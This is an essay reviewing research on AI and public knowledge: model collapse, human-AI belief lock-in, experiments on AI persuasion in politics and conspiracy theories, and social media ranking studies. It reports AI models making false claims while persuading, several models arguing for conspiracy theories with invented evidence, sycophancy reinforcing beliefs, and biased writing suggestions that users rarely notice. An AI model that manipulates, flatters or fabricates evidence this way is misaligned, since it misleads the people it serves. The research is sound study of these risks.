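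Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence that activity fell on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, as people turned to AI for the same help. A study of Wikipedia found less reading and writing of articles on subjects where ChatGPT is a good substitute. Both findings support the claim that AI use lowers contributions, but they don't establish that general knowledge shrank as a result.

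*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) points out that the result depends on how strongly effort responds to advice, which nobody measured for the model. It also objects to the assumption that AI cannot create general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues partly address this objection in an extension where AI generates some general knowledge, and find that some knowledge then survives the collapse. They propose making personal advice deliberately less precise. *Cognitive Commons* considers this infeasible in most cases, for political and competitive reasons, and prefers investment in institutions that collect and check human knowledge, which include newspapers.

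### Models trained on the output of other models

Peterson took his idea partly from model collapse, a problem in machine learning in which models deteriorate when they are trained on the output of earlier models. In a well-known demonstration that Peterson reproduces, Shumailov and colleagues gave a small language model a passage about medieval church towers to continue. The original model wrote about church architecture. After nine generations, each trained on the previous one's output, the model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

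A bell curve is enough to show the cause. A set of 100 examples drawn from it will tend to include too few extreme ones. If a model uses the standard maximum-likelihood formula to estimate the variance, a measure of spread, the result is on average 1 percent too small. The next model learns from the first one's output and loses another 1 percent, so after 100 generations only about 37 percent of the original variance remains on average. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) describes a proof that the variance eventually reaches zero, so that the model produces the same value every time. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) treats the process as a random walk, in which each generation's errors add to the earlier ones.

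Researchers disagree about how likely model collapse is in practice. In many early experiments, each generation's data replaced the previous generation's, but on the real internet old text mostly remains. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) reports that collapse does not occur when developers keep the original data and add synthetic data to it, and proves for a simple kind of model that the error then stays below a fixed limit. Other researchers argue that this only delays collapse. Even if it prevents collapse, the final model may be worse than one trained only on real data, according to a result described in *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025).

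Keeping old data solves only part of the problem for news. A complete newspaper archive up to 2020 can keep a model's English from degenerating, but it contains nothing about deaths at a hospital last winter, which someone has to investigate.

### When people and models learn from each other

Even if people wrote all the training data, some of the beliefs in it might have come from a language model. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) suggest that this creates a feedback loop in which a model learns what people believe and repeats it to them, they become more confident in it, and a later model learns from their confidence. They call it lock-in when one set of ideas becomes dominant and persistent while the alternatives fade away.

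The mathematical model has N members, one AI and the rest people, who all try to estimate the same fixed quantity, such as the death rate at a hospital. In every round, each person makes an independent but imprecise measurement. The AI combines everyone's beliefs and announces the result, which each person adds to the evidence from her own measurements. She mistakenly treats the AI as an independent source, although its estimate already includes her own belief, so she counts her evidence twice. The AI then includes her inflated confidence in its next announcement, which spreads it to everyone else.

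The outcome depends on how much weight the AI gives each person's belief, λ₁, and how much weight each person gives the AI's, λ₂. Lock-in occurs if

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

Suppose there are 100 people, and both weights are 0.1. The AI takes in a tenth of each person's confidence, for a total of ten times one person's confidence. Each person then accepts a tenth of that total, so the confidence comes back at its original size. If both weights were 0.2, it would come back four times as large each time. Confidence from repetition would then grow exponentially, while new measurements would add to it only at a steady rate, so new evidence would soon hardly matter.

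Qiu and colleagues checked this with 15 simulated runs on either side of the threshold. The group's belief moved towards the truth when the product was 0.9, but settled on a false value every time when it was 1.1.

The false value the group settles on can be close to the truth. If 100 people make unrelated mistakes, their early measurements average out fairly close to it, and the theorem implies only that the group won't reach it exactly. But if people have all read the same wrong article, their mistakes are related and may not cancel out. In the model, the truth also never changes, whereas a town locked into a roughly correct view of its hospital could miss a later decline. Missing that decline might be worse for democratic control than a small initial error.

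The condition is harder to meet in practice than in the model. Qiu and colleagues note that people may trust an average of millions of opinions less than a conversation with five friends, so a large N doesn't guarantee lock-in. The model also leaves out conversations between people, fact-checking, and anything an AI learns independently of people, such as the result of a calculation. With only one user, the product λ₁ × λ₂ must exceed 1, so either the person or the AI must trust the other's belief more than its own. A very sycophantic assistant might meet that condition.

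To study opinions expressed in ordinary language, Qiu and colleagues had 100 copies of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Nano play members of the public. The copies started with opinions from a Reddit forum on subjects such as population decline and the legacy of the US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg. Another copy acted as an expert, but its only information was the group's opinions. On all four subjects, the group ended up near one extreme, at about 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, the researchers instructed the agents to trust the expert and gave them no new evidence, and identical models probably reach agreement more readily than people do.

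Real media have some features of this loop. Developers train new models on recent text and on users' ratings, and many users treat an assistant as a neutral outsider. Qiu and colleagues looked for the loop's effects in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's models through a free website over about a year. They measured the variety of people's own messages that touched on morality, politics or religion. If the hypothesis is right, variety should fall over time, and faster after a new version of the model arrives.

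The results were mixed. Variety fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three version changes for which Qiu and colleagues had data. When they followed individual heavy users, all six measures pointed towards less variety after updates, but only two were statistically significant. Messages are also an imperfect guide to beliefs, since people may ask about fewer subjects without changing their minds about any of them. Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they are not yet certain why the drops occur. They suggest that AI companies could find out by running randomised experiments, as could researchers using a browser extension that alters a chatbot's replies.

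## Experiments on how far AI conversation changes opinions

The models of reliance and lock-in are based on the assumption that a language model can change what people believe. Researchers have tested this in randomised experiments, usually by asking people for their opinion before and after they exchange messages with a model for several minutes. These conversations shift opinions, often by more than political advertising does. The effect of one conversation months later, or outside a paid study, is less certain.

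### AI against debaters and canvassers

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with several kinds of human persuader. They ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, in which 6,923 people held 18,978 conversations. They preregistered all four, recording their hypotheses and methods before collecting the data.

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a statement about British policy from 0 to 100. A computer then paired them at random with a person or an AI model that argued for the statement. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was a person or an AI. The pairs exchanged typed messages for a median of 14 minutes, and participants then rated the statement again. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something unrelated to politics, so that the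 researchers could subtract any change that would have happened anyway. The AI persuaders were leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, instructed to argue by providing information.

AI shifted opinions by about 13 points more than the control conversation did. Every group of people did worse:

| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public (132) | 4.7 | 8.2 |
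| Professional canvassers (19) | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament (87) | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters (56) | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The tournament winners were the best of 1,154 people who competed over three weeks. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. All the debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policy statements themselves, spent about eight paid hours on research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

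Even the most persuasive person seems to have changed opinions less than AI did. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated each person's effect separately, allowing for luck, and the highest estimate was 9.9 points, 4 points below AI's. Of the participants who had initially opposed the statement, 48 percent supported it after talking to AI, compared with between 24 and 34 percent after talking to a person.

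Forty-three of the debaters came back for coaching. They practised against the AI that had beaten them, saw how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's opinion, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Their effect on opinions rose by only 1 point, which could be chance, and the AI's effect was still 4.1 points larger.

### Why the quantity of information seems to matter

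The debaters averaged 54 words and about 95 seconds per reply. The AI models wrote 294 words in less than a second. In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues limited some of the AI models to roughly the debaters' length and speed. Under those limits, AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points and a 95 percent confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

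The models were apparently no better than a champion debater at persuading people in fifty words. Their advantage came from being able to say more. The limit cut their factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Participants also rated the limited models about 12 points lower for the strength of their arguments and for how much participants learned from them. Ratings for being enjoyable and understanding fell only about half as much, which suggests that the models had not been persuading people through charm.

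Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasiveness. After adjusting for the number of claims, Hackenburg and colleagues could no longer detect a difference in persuasiveness between AI and people.

This is good evidence that AI's lead depends on volume, but weaker evidence that the claims themselves persuade people. The limit changed the length, speed and content of the replies together, and the researchers did not randomly assign the number of claims. People may take many arguments as a sign of a strong case, or a long list may be more likely to include the one argument that matters to them. Long, rapid replies may also leave them less time to think of objections.

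Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Participants who received a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had made things up, so people's own suspicion is a poor safeguard against false claims.

Slowing AI down would not remove the advantage of using it, because the limited models still matched coached champions, and a campaign can more easily run thousands of copies of a model than hire thousands of champions.

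In the fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether AI could change what people do. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Some first talked to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. Others first talked to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which had instructions to explain what individual donations achieve. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and Claude increased it by 21.3 pence. But giving away part of an unexpected £1 bonus is a small sacrifice, and the canvassers had to type to strangers who could not see or hear them.

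### What makes one model more persuasive than another

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, reports an earlier and larger set of experiments that shows which choices by developers matter most. In these experiments, 76,977 British adults talked to 19 models about 707 political issues. Conversation was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) found in three experiments with 4,829 people that written messages have some effect too.

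Larger models were only moderately more persuasive. A tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added about 1.6 points. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than its August 2024 version, although the two were probably the same size. The difference presumably came from post-training, so a routine update can make an assistant considerably more persuasive, whether or not the developer intends it.

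Hackenburg and colleagues also trained models to persuade. They used 56,283 conversations to build a second model that predicted how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, and the software sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download, from about 6 points to 9, roughly the same as the older GPT-4o. Rules that bind only the largest AI companies would therefore not stop others from using persuasive AI.

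The wording of the instructions also mattered. A model told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 points, and one told to focus on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Some techniques that psychologists recommend did worse than the basic instruction, including moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own moral values.

Giving the model information about the participant made it only about 0.4 points more persuasive in these experiments, though many people fear that AI will use personal data to exploit each voter's weaknesses. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. In Salvi and colleagues' debates, however, GPT-4 was more persuasive than people when it was given its opponents' demographic details. In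 the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues call the evidence mixed, with some studies finding gains of around 3 points and others little or nothing. Privacy rules might therefore do less to limit AI persuasion than their supporters hope.

Making the models more persuasive also made them somewhat less accurate. Across all the 2025 experiments, 81 percent of the models' claims were accurate. But when Hackenburg and colleagues told the newer GPT-4o to concentrate on information, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78 to 62 percent. They estimated that a model combining the most persuasive settings would move opinions by 15.9 points, and that almost 30 percent of its claims would be inaccurate.

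The false claims were probably a by-product of asking models for many facts. When the researchers told one model to invent evidence, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive. A model that has to supply 25 facts in a few minutes may run out of reliable information and fill the gap with guesses.

It is hard to say how much of this counts as manipulation. Bengio and colleagues define manipulation as influencing people without their full awareness or understanding, and contrast it with rational persuasion by honest argument. A participant who changes her mind after reading 37 claims, most of them true, could have been manipulated or rationally persuaded. The experiments measure how much her opinion changed and usually how accurate the claims were, but not whether she would still hold her new opinion after checking the claims.

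### Election campaigns

*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes experiments by Hause Lin and colleagues on real elections. More than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. One of Lin's co-authors told Science in Poland that the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, while the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points towards Trump. He said this was roughly four times the effect of traditional advertising in the 2016 and 2020 campaigns. The shifts were measured on a 100-point scale of preference, so a 3.9-point shift does not mean that 3.9 percent of people changed their vote.

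The effect was almost three times as large among about 1,500 Canadians in the week before their 2025 election. It was larger still when around 500 people in Massachusetts discussed a ballot proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs. Most voters have firm opinions about Donald Trump and few have thought much about psychedelics, so AI may have the most influence on matters that get little public attention. These include much of what governments do, such as making decisions about local hospitals.

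In Canada, the effect fell by more than half when the researchers stopped the model from using facts. This is more direct evidence for the information explanation than a correlation, because the researchers controlled what the model could say.

Lin and colleagues told the models to stick to the facts, and most of the claims were accurate. However, the models made more false claims when supporting right-leaning candidates, a pattern that held across countries and models. In a commentary quoted in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, the political scientist Lisa Argyle wrote that persuasive fabrications with a political bias fundamentally threaten the legitimacy of democratic government. Nature Asia (2025) notes that the participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, yet they still changed their minds. The experiments don't capture voters' usual ability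 to avoid such conversations if they want to.

### Weakening and strengthening belief in conspiracy theories

Conversations with AI can also correct mistaken beliefs. In a 2024 experiment that Bengio and colleagues summarise, 2,190 people discussed a conspiracy theory with a model that argued against it. Three exchanges reduced their belief by 16.5 points, and the effect was still present two months later. Conspiracy theories are hard to dislodge, so this result encouraged people who hoped that AI would improve public knowledge.

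Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, repeated the test on new conspiracy theories, which lack the decades of evidence against them that well-known ones have. They ran it within days of the attempt to assassinate Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Participants who believed in a conspiracy and discussed it with the model lowered their belief by about 7 points more than those who discussed something else with it, and by about 6 points more than those who read a list of the known facts.

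The smaller effect fits the idea that persuasion depends on information, but the quantity of facts is not the whole explanation. After the attack on Trump, the model still had an effect even though almost nothing was known about the gunman. It used less evidence than in conversations about older theories, asked more questions, and more often advised people to wait for reliable information. It is uncertain whether the effects last. People who had talked to the model about the first attempt on Trump's life were less likely to suspect a cover-up of the second attempt two months later, but conversations after Kirk's death had no clear effect on beliefs about a later shooting at a church in Michigan.

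The same conversational skill can spread false beliefs. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had a model argue for or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were false. A version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards lowered belief by 12.1 points when arguing against a theory and raised it by 13.6 when arguing for one. The standard version had almost the same effects. Participants rated the arguments for the theories as stronger and more informative than those against, and came away trusting AI more.

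Some of the results suggest that truth has an advantage. Arguments against a theory were more likely than arguments for it to shift belief by 40 points or more. After a second conversation corrected the false claims, belief fell below its starting level. Participants also drafted social media posts before and after talking to the model. Those who heard the case against a theory became much less willing to publish posts supporting it, while those who heard the case for it showed little change in willingness. People may need to be more certain of a claim to repeat it in public than to believe it. If so, fewer false beliefs would spread than private opinions suggest.

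Developers can also make a model less effective at promoting conspiracy theories. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, its effect when arguing for conspiracy theories fell by almost two-thirds, to 4.6 points, while its effect when arguing against them hardly changed. This seems to conflict with the finding that invented evidence did not make a model more persuasive about politics. One explanation is that true facts support both sides of most policy questions, but few support the claim that the moon landing was fake. The remaining effect came partly from true statements chosen and arranged to mislead, which fact-checkers would struggle to flag.

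In their final experiment, Costello and colleagues gave four newer models permission to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in the theories by 16 to 23 points. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 mostly ignored the instruction and argued against the theories, lowering belief by 14 points. So safeguards can work, but whether an assistant has them depends on the company that builds it.

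### Opinions that change during writing

An assistant can also influence people who have not asked for its opinion. Bengio and colleagues report an experiment in which 1,506 people wrote about social media for about five minutes with biased AI suggestions. Their views moved by 13 percentage points, and fewer than 30 percent noticed the bias. The shift was about as large as that from a much longer argument with a leading model, although the two studies measured different things and are hard to compare.

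Influence through writing suggestions may be especially relevant to the news. People use AI to draft posts, letters and articles, and they are unlikely to be on guard against suggestions for finishing their own sentences. The suggestions can affect readers as well as writers, and they can end up in the training data of later models, as the lock-in hypothesis supposes. Bengio and colleagues describe this kind of influence as understudied.

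### Whether persuasion could work on a whole society

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) reports two experiments with 10,417 people, in which language models were about as persuasive as real campaign advertisements. A message has to reach people before it can persuade them, so the paper also counts the cost of getting their attention. It estimates that AI would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods. A campaign could therefore persuade up to twice as many people with the same money, but only if enough voters agreed to talk to a chatbot. The paper concludes that chatbots probably do not yet pose a substantial threat to democracy.

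Arithmetic supports the sceptics. If a campaign persuaded 2 percent of voters to have a conversation that moved them by 13 points, average opinion would change by about a quarter of a point. This could decide a very close election but would not give anyone control of public opinion.

Researchers also paid their participants. In the 2025 experiments, people could leave after two exchanges without losing any pay, and they stayed for seven on average, so many presumably found the conversation interesting. But they had already signed up and set aside time for a study. Bengio and colleagues add that changing one's mind has more serious consequences in ordinary life than in an experiment. They also found little systematic evidence that AI manipulation in the real world was more effective than human manipulation. Only about 1 percent of content flagged as misleading on social media was classified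 as AI-generated.

The best reply to the sceptics is that some persuaders already have an audience. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, and cite evidence that these conversations can shift people's views. A company that wanted to influence its users would not have to buy their attention, and a government might pressure the company to do so. Groups of coordinated AI accounts, known as AI swarms, could also join existing discussions. Labelling messages as AI-generated might not help much, since it has not so far made them less persuasive.

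If rival campaigns all use AI, their efforts may partly cancel out. Small charities and local activists might gain, because they could never afford professional persuaders. None of the main experiments had two AI systems argue opposite sides to the same person at once. The closest test is the correction that followed the conspiracy conversations. It more than reversed the false belief, but participants had just learned that the first conversation had misled them, and nobody reliably tells people this in real politics.

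Equal access would also leave model developers with a great deal of influence. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that developers could favor one side of a contest by deciding which positions their models will argue for. GPT-5.2's refusal to promote conspiracy theories is a welcome use of that power, but a company could also make its assistant argue badly for a tax on AI companies.

Almost all of these studies used text. People might be more persuasive face to face, where they can build rapport, and they might influence friends more than the strangers in the experiments. AI can also speak, but there is little reason to expect speech alone to make it much more persuasive, since recent studies of political messages found video only slightly more persuasive than text.

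The most reassuring finding is that the effects fade quickly. About a third of the effect in the American election experiment remained after a month. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues got new ratings from 2,782 of their participants, five to ten months after the original conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. When participants in the donation experiment received another £1, neither AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on how much of it they gave.

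A campaign needs its effect to last only until polling day, and an assistant can return to a subject every week. Hackenburg and colleagues list repeated conversations as a question for future research. If each conversation added to what remained of the previous one's effect, small effects could build up, much as reliance does in Oberman's model. If people instead grew tired of the arguments or learned to discount them, a single conversation might have close to the largest effect that AI could achieve.

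## Field experiments on social media ranking

A social media feed reaches its users every day, whereas a chatbot can persuade only the people who talk to it. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which half of American adults said they at least sometimes get news from social media.

### How a ranking algorithm orders posts

xAI, the company behind X's feed, published the code in January 2026 and a major update in May, according to a walkthrough by the blogger nisalrenuja (2026). When a user opens the feed, the system gathers a few thousand posts, some from accounts she follows and some from strangers. A neural network predicts how likely she is to react to each post in various ways. xAI's *x algorithm*, the documentation for the code, describes a post's final score as a weighted combination of these predictions.

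Another walkthrough, *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, counts about sixty predictions, including whether the user will like, reply to, share or report the post, and how long she will look at it. The system multiplies each prediction by a weight, adds up the results and sorts the posts by their totals. It then makes adjustments, such as lowering the scores of posts from strangers by a quarter.

A like has a weight of 0.5 and a reply has a weight of 5. Suppose the system has three posts for a user and considers only likes and replies:

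| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score if replies weigh 5 | Score if replies weigh 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's holiday photo | 30% | 1% | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| A newspaper article on hospital deaths | 16% | 2% | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| An insult aimed at a political party | 4% | 6% | 0.32 | 0.08 |

The insult scores 0.04 × 0.5 + 0.06 × 5, or 0.32, and comes first. If an engineer lowered the weight of replies to 1, the insult would come last, even though the user and the posts were the same. X does adjust this weight, raising it from 5 to 20 for original posts between people who follow each other.

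The weights apply to predictions about how one user will react, not to reactions a post has already received. A report has a weight of −234, but this does not mean that one report cancels 468 likes, as a rumour claimed. If the network predicted a one-in-a-thousand chance that our user would report the insult, the insult's score would fall by 0.234, which would also put it last.

### What ranking by engagement favours

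A post can get a lot of engagement (likes, replies and time spent) by making people angry. Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested this on Twitter (now X) in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). In February 2023 they collected, for each of 806 users, the ten tweets that the algorithm ranked highest and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated both sets, mixed in random order.

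The tweets the algorithm picked expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the opposing political side, by 0.24. They also made users feel worse about that side. Users did not prefer the political tweets it picked, so engagement was a poor guide to what they said they wanted. However, the study recorded immediate reactions to single tweets, and those reactions may not last.

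### Turning the algorithm off and on

Academics working with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, looked for more lasting effects during the 2020 US election. In studies published in 2023, they gave some users a chronological feed, removed reshared posts from the feeds of others, and showed a third group less content from like-minded sources. The chronological feed changed the political content people saw and lowered their engagement. But none of the changes had a detectable effect on polarisation or other political attitudes.

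Gauthier and colleagues suspected that turning off a feed's algorithm might not undo its earlier effects. In summer 2023 they randomly assigned X users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The main sample had 4,965 people. About three-quarters of participants had been using the algorithmic feed, X's default, and the rest had chosen the chronological one.

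Among people who started on the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm moved opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, 25 percent of those who switched called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20 percent of those who stayed. Switching from the algorithmic to the chronological feed had no comparable effect, which agrees with the Meta studies. Neither switch affected which party people supported or their affective polarisation, meaning how much more warmly they felt towards their own party than the other.

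Part of the explanation may be that the algorithm changed which accounts people followed. Those who switched to it became more likely to follow conservative activists, and their chronological feeds then contained 60 percent more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. People who turn the algorithm off therefore still see posts from accounts it led them to follow. If the same is true of Facebook, the 2020 experiments came too late to detect the algorithm's main effect. This would also help explain why people who left Facebook entirely in a 2018 experiment became less polarised.

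The difference may have other causes. Only about 1,200 people started on X's chronological feed, and they may have chosen it because they react differently to algorithms. X's algorithm also favoured conservative posts, whereas one that amplified both sides might leave average opinion unchanged. The two sets of results agree on polarisation and partisanship, which Gauthier and colleagues think are harder to change in a few weeks than views on current events.

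Gauthier and colleagues cite an earlier study which found that the algorithm already favoured right-wing content when Twitter introduced it in 2016, so the political lean may not be due to Elon Musk, who bought the company in 2022. Users would struggle to detect the lean in their own feeds.

The algorithm also showed people less news and more posts from political activists. Posts from news organisations made up 27 percent of the chronological feed but 11 percent of the algorithmic one, while the share from political activists rose from 22 to 27 percent. The experiment did not test whether people knew less as a result.

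### Moving hostile posts up or down

Switching to a chronological feed changes many things at once, and their effects may cancel out. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) instead changed the position of one kind of post. Their browser extension intercepted X's feed before it appeared on the screen, and a large language model flagged political posts that expressed at least four of eight attitudes, such as support for partisan violence or opposition to bipartisan cooperation.

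The experiment lasted ten days in summer 2024 and had 1,256 participants. They used X as normal for the first three days. For the next seven, the extension moved flagged posts far down the feed for some people and added more of them for others. Participants rated their feelings towards the opposing party from 0 degrees (cold) to 100 (warm). Compared with control groups, people who saw fewer hostile posts became 2.1 degrees warmer, and those who saw more became 2.5 degrees colder.

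Both effects are uncertain, and the confidence interval for the first runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. The final survey took place the day after the experiment, so it can't show how long the change lasted. But the results are better evidence about cause than a comparison of whole feeds, because moving the same kind of post in opposite directions had opposite effects. The published version, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (*Science*, 2025), found no detectable difference between the parties.

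The method could be used for harm as easily as for good. The extension made people colder towards their opponents by adding only about 11 hostile posts a day, and roughly three-quarters of all participants said they noticed no effect on their experience of X. A platform's owner, or a government with influence over the owner, could make a similar change for every user.

### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

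In the largest independent test so far, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) compared five ranking algorithms for improving social media feeds. Three were entries in a competition the researchers held, and two were their own. For up to six months around the 2024 US election, 9,386 people used Facebook, Reddit and X through a browser extension that either applied one of the algorithms or left their feeds unchanged.

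Some algorithms used bridging, which means selecting content that people who usually disagree with each other rate highly. X already uses a form of it to choose fact-checking notes. The experiment, however, collected no such ratings. One algorithm replaced political posts with others that a language model predicted both average Republicans and average Democrats would value. Two others promoted posts with qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and one of these also demoted insults and outrage. The remaining two added news from 95 outlets or showed posts that contradicted stereotypes about the parties.

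On average, the algorithms narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other by 1.5 degrees. Stray and colleagues compare this with a long-term rise in the gap of about 0.6 degrees a year, which makes the effect sound larger than it is. The change on their full index of polarisation was 0.027 standard deviations, which *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team's own summary, calls small. They tested ten main outcomes, so one result that narrowly passed the usual test of significance could be due to chance. The result is more convincing because the estimates for all five algorithms point in the same direction and roughly agree with Piccardi and colleagues' result.

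Only two of the algorithms, considered separately, had a statistically significant effect on polarisation. One added news, and the other both promoted constructive posts and demoted outrage. The algorithm that only promoted constructive posts did not have a significant effect, and neither did the one designed to find posts both parties would value. The evidence for bridging as a way to rank a whole feed is therefore still weak.

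The most disappointing result for democratic control is that people did not score significantly better on questions about the news, even though the algorithm that added news filled up to 15 percent of the feed with it. Showing voters an article about the hospital may not be enough for them to read and remember it.

### Ranking by what users say they want

Bridging requires someone to decide what is good for public debate. A platform could instead rank posts by each user's stated preferences. Milli and colleagues simulated this by reordering their collected tweets to match what each user said she wanted to see. The new feeds contained less anger and less hostility towards the other side, but they may have favoured posts that agreed with the user's views, so a user could be content with her feed and never learn why her neighbours vote differently.

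People may also want incompatible things. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied the mismatch between X's feed and its users' values in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*. According to Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*, 715 American users of X completed a questionnaire about values such as tolerance, and the researchers tracked which posts these users engaged with. One of the researchers told Engadget that the algorithm does not treat all kinds of engagement equally. Changing how much each kind counts might therefore bring a feed closer to its users' values while still using engagement to rank posts.

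Some researchers would let users set the priorities themselves. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) describes a system by Kolluri and colleagues in which people reorder their own feeds by 78 values, including wisdom and usefulness. In *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System* (2026), Wu, Liu and colleagues showed 19 people a mock-up of TikTok with sliders that controlled how much their searches, clicks or friends' activity affected recommendations. Participants wanted more active influence of this kind, but current platforms mostly offer on-off switches.

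People who like a mock-up may not use the controls every day. X already offered a chronological feed in 2023, but three-quarters of Gauthier and colleagues' participants were still using the default. Unless people use such controls much more than that, the company that sets the default will continue to decide most of what they see.

### Independent software between platform and user

The experiments also showed that outsiders can rank a platform's posts. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024) is a practical guide to doing this with a browser extension, without the company's cooperation. Stanford University's *Social media research tool lowers the political temperature* (2025) reports that Piccardi's team released its code so that others could build their own rankers. In principle, a library, a newspaper or a political party could offer one, and a user who disliked it could choose another without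 leaving the platform or her friends there.

This currently works mainly on computers. Bemmann and Murtezaj (2025), in *Rethinking News and Media System Design Towards Positive Societal Implications*, note that few mobile browsers support such extensions, although most social media use now happens on phones and tablets. Reaching those users would probably require the platforms' consent or a law compelling them to allow it.

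Platforms may refuse to adopt the new algorithms because they earn money from people's time. In Stray and colleagues' experiment, the algorithms reduced daily use by about 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit, but increased it by 19 seconds on X. Stray and colleagues infer that an algorithm can sometimes be better for society without being worse for business. In a preprint, Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in engagement, though they acknowledge that a larger study might detect a small one. The change would probably cost a platform little, but a company in close competition might still refuse.

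Users may object too. People given the new algorithms reported slightly worse experiences on social media, mostly because of the algorithms that added news or challenged stereotypes. Stray and colleagues don't know why, but suggest that the news may have upset people or the algorithms may have removed posts they cared about. If users can choose their own algorithm, many might reject the one that did most to reduce their hostility.

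A deeper objection is that an independent ranker gives a new group the power to decide what people see. Bemmann and Murtezaj warn designers against assuming that their own idea of what is good for people is right. Stray and colleagues reply that they want to make conflict constructive, not to remove it or enforce agreement. That still requires judging which posts are constructive, and in their experiment AI did the judging. Two of the algorithms used software from Jigsaw, a unit of Google that partly funded those tests, and another used OpenAI's GPT-4o. If most independent rankers used the same few models, people who switched rankers would still be exposed to the same errors.

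Without an independent ranker, the platform decides how to order posts. Someone has to order them, and even a chronological feed favours accounts that post often. An independent ranker with published criteria would at least let users see its purpose and replace it if it goes wrong. This would give users more control than they have now, provided they have several rankers to choose from and actually switch.

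### Whole societies and longer periods

All these experiments compare people who live in the same society. If politicians have learned from engagement ranking to write angrier posts, people in the treatment and control groups both see angrier politicians, on television as well as online. The comparison cancels out any effect the two groups share, so a ranking system could change a whole country without these experiments detecting it.

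Stray and colleagues expect better ranking to have larger benefits if a platform applied it to everyone, because users who became less hostile would share less hostile posts, and politicians and journalists might write differently to reach them. That is plausible, but people who post for attention might also learn to make hostile posts look constructive to the ranking software. An experiment that changes the feeds of a few thousand people gives politicians no reason to change their posts in either way.

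Stray and colleagues argue that six months was probably long enough to measure a stable effect, because users usually adjust to a new algorithm within about three months. But someone who joins a platform at fifteen may use it for decades, and over that time the effects could build up, or fade as they learn to discount what they see. Researchers can't easily measure these long-term effects, because platforms can change their algorithms at any time without telling anyone.

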